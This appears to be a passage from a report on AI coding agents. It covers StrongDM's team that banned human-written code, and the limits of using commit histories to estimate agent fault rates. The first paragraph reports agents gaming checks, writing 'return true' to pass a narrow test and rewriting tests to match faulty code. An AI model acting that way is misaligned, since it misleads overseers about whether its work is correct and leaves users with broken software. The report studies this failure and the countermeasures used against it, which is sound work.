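In July 2025 StrongDM, which sells access-control software, set up a team whose rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) reports that the agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite a test in the repository to match faulty code.

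The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. Language models estimate how many of the program's runs would satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour. People still define what the software should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter.

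Keeping the scenarios elsewhere makes it harder for an agent to special-case them. But agents revise the code until it meets the scenarios, so the scenarios are acceptance tests rather than held-out tests. A program could still fail in situations the scenarios don't cover, or where an imitation of a service behaves differently from the real one.

McCarthy writes that since an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5, long runs have accumulated correct work rather than errors. He gives no measurements, and much newer models still accumulated failures in the experiments described in the previous section. But those agents had no comparable outside checks, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict.

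### Faults that nobody has found

A project's history records only the faults that someone has noticed. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), for example, searches for commit messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". This search finds real mistakes, but only those that a developer noticed, blamed on AI and described in a commit message.

The same problem affects estimates of how often agents are wrong. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had a full 30 days of follow-up for 4,505 agent pull requests, and 4.5% received a confirmed fix. That would happen if 5% of the changes were faulty and developers found nine in ten of the faults within a month, or if 15% were faulty and they found three in ten. The comparison with people has the same weakness, because agents will appear worse if developers check agents' code more closely than people's after merging it, and better if they check it less closely.

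Most of these records cover short periods, and longer follow-up would reveal more faults. The compiler project lasted two weeks and OpenAI's account covers five months, while some of the Linux regressions described earlier took most of a year to resolve. Agents from 2025 wrote most of the code in the open-source studies, so newer agents may have different fault rates.
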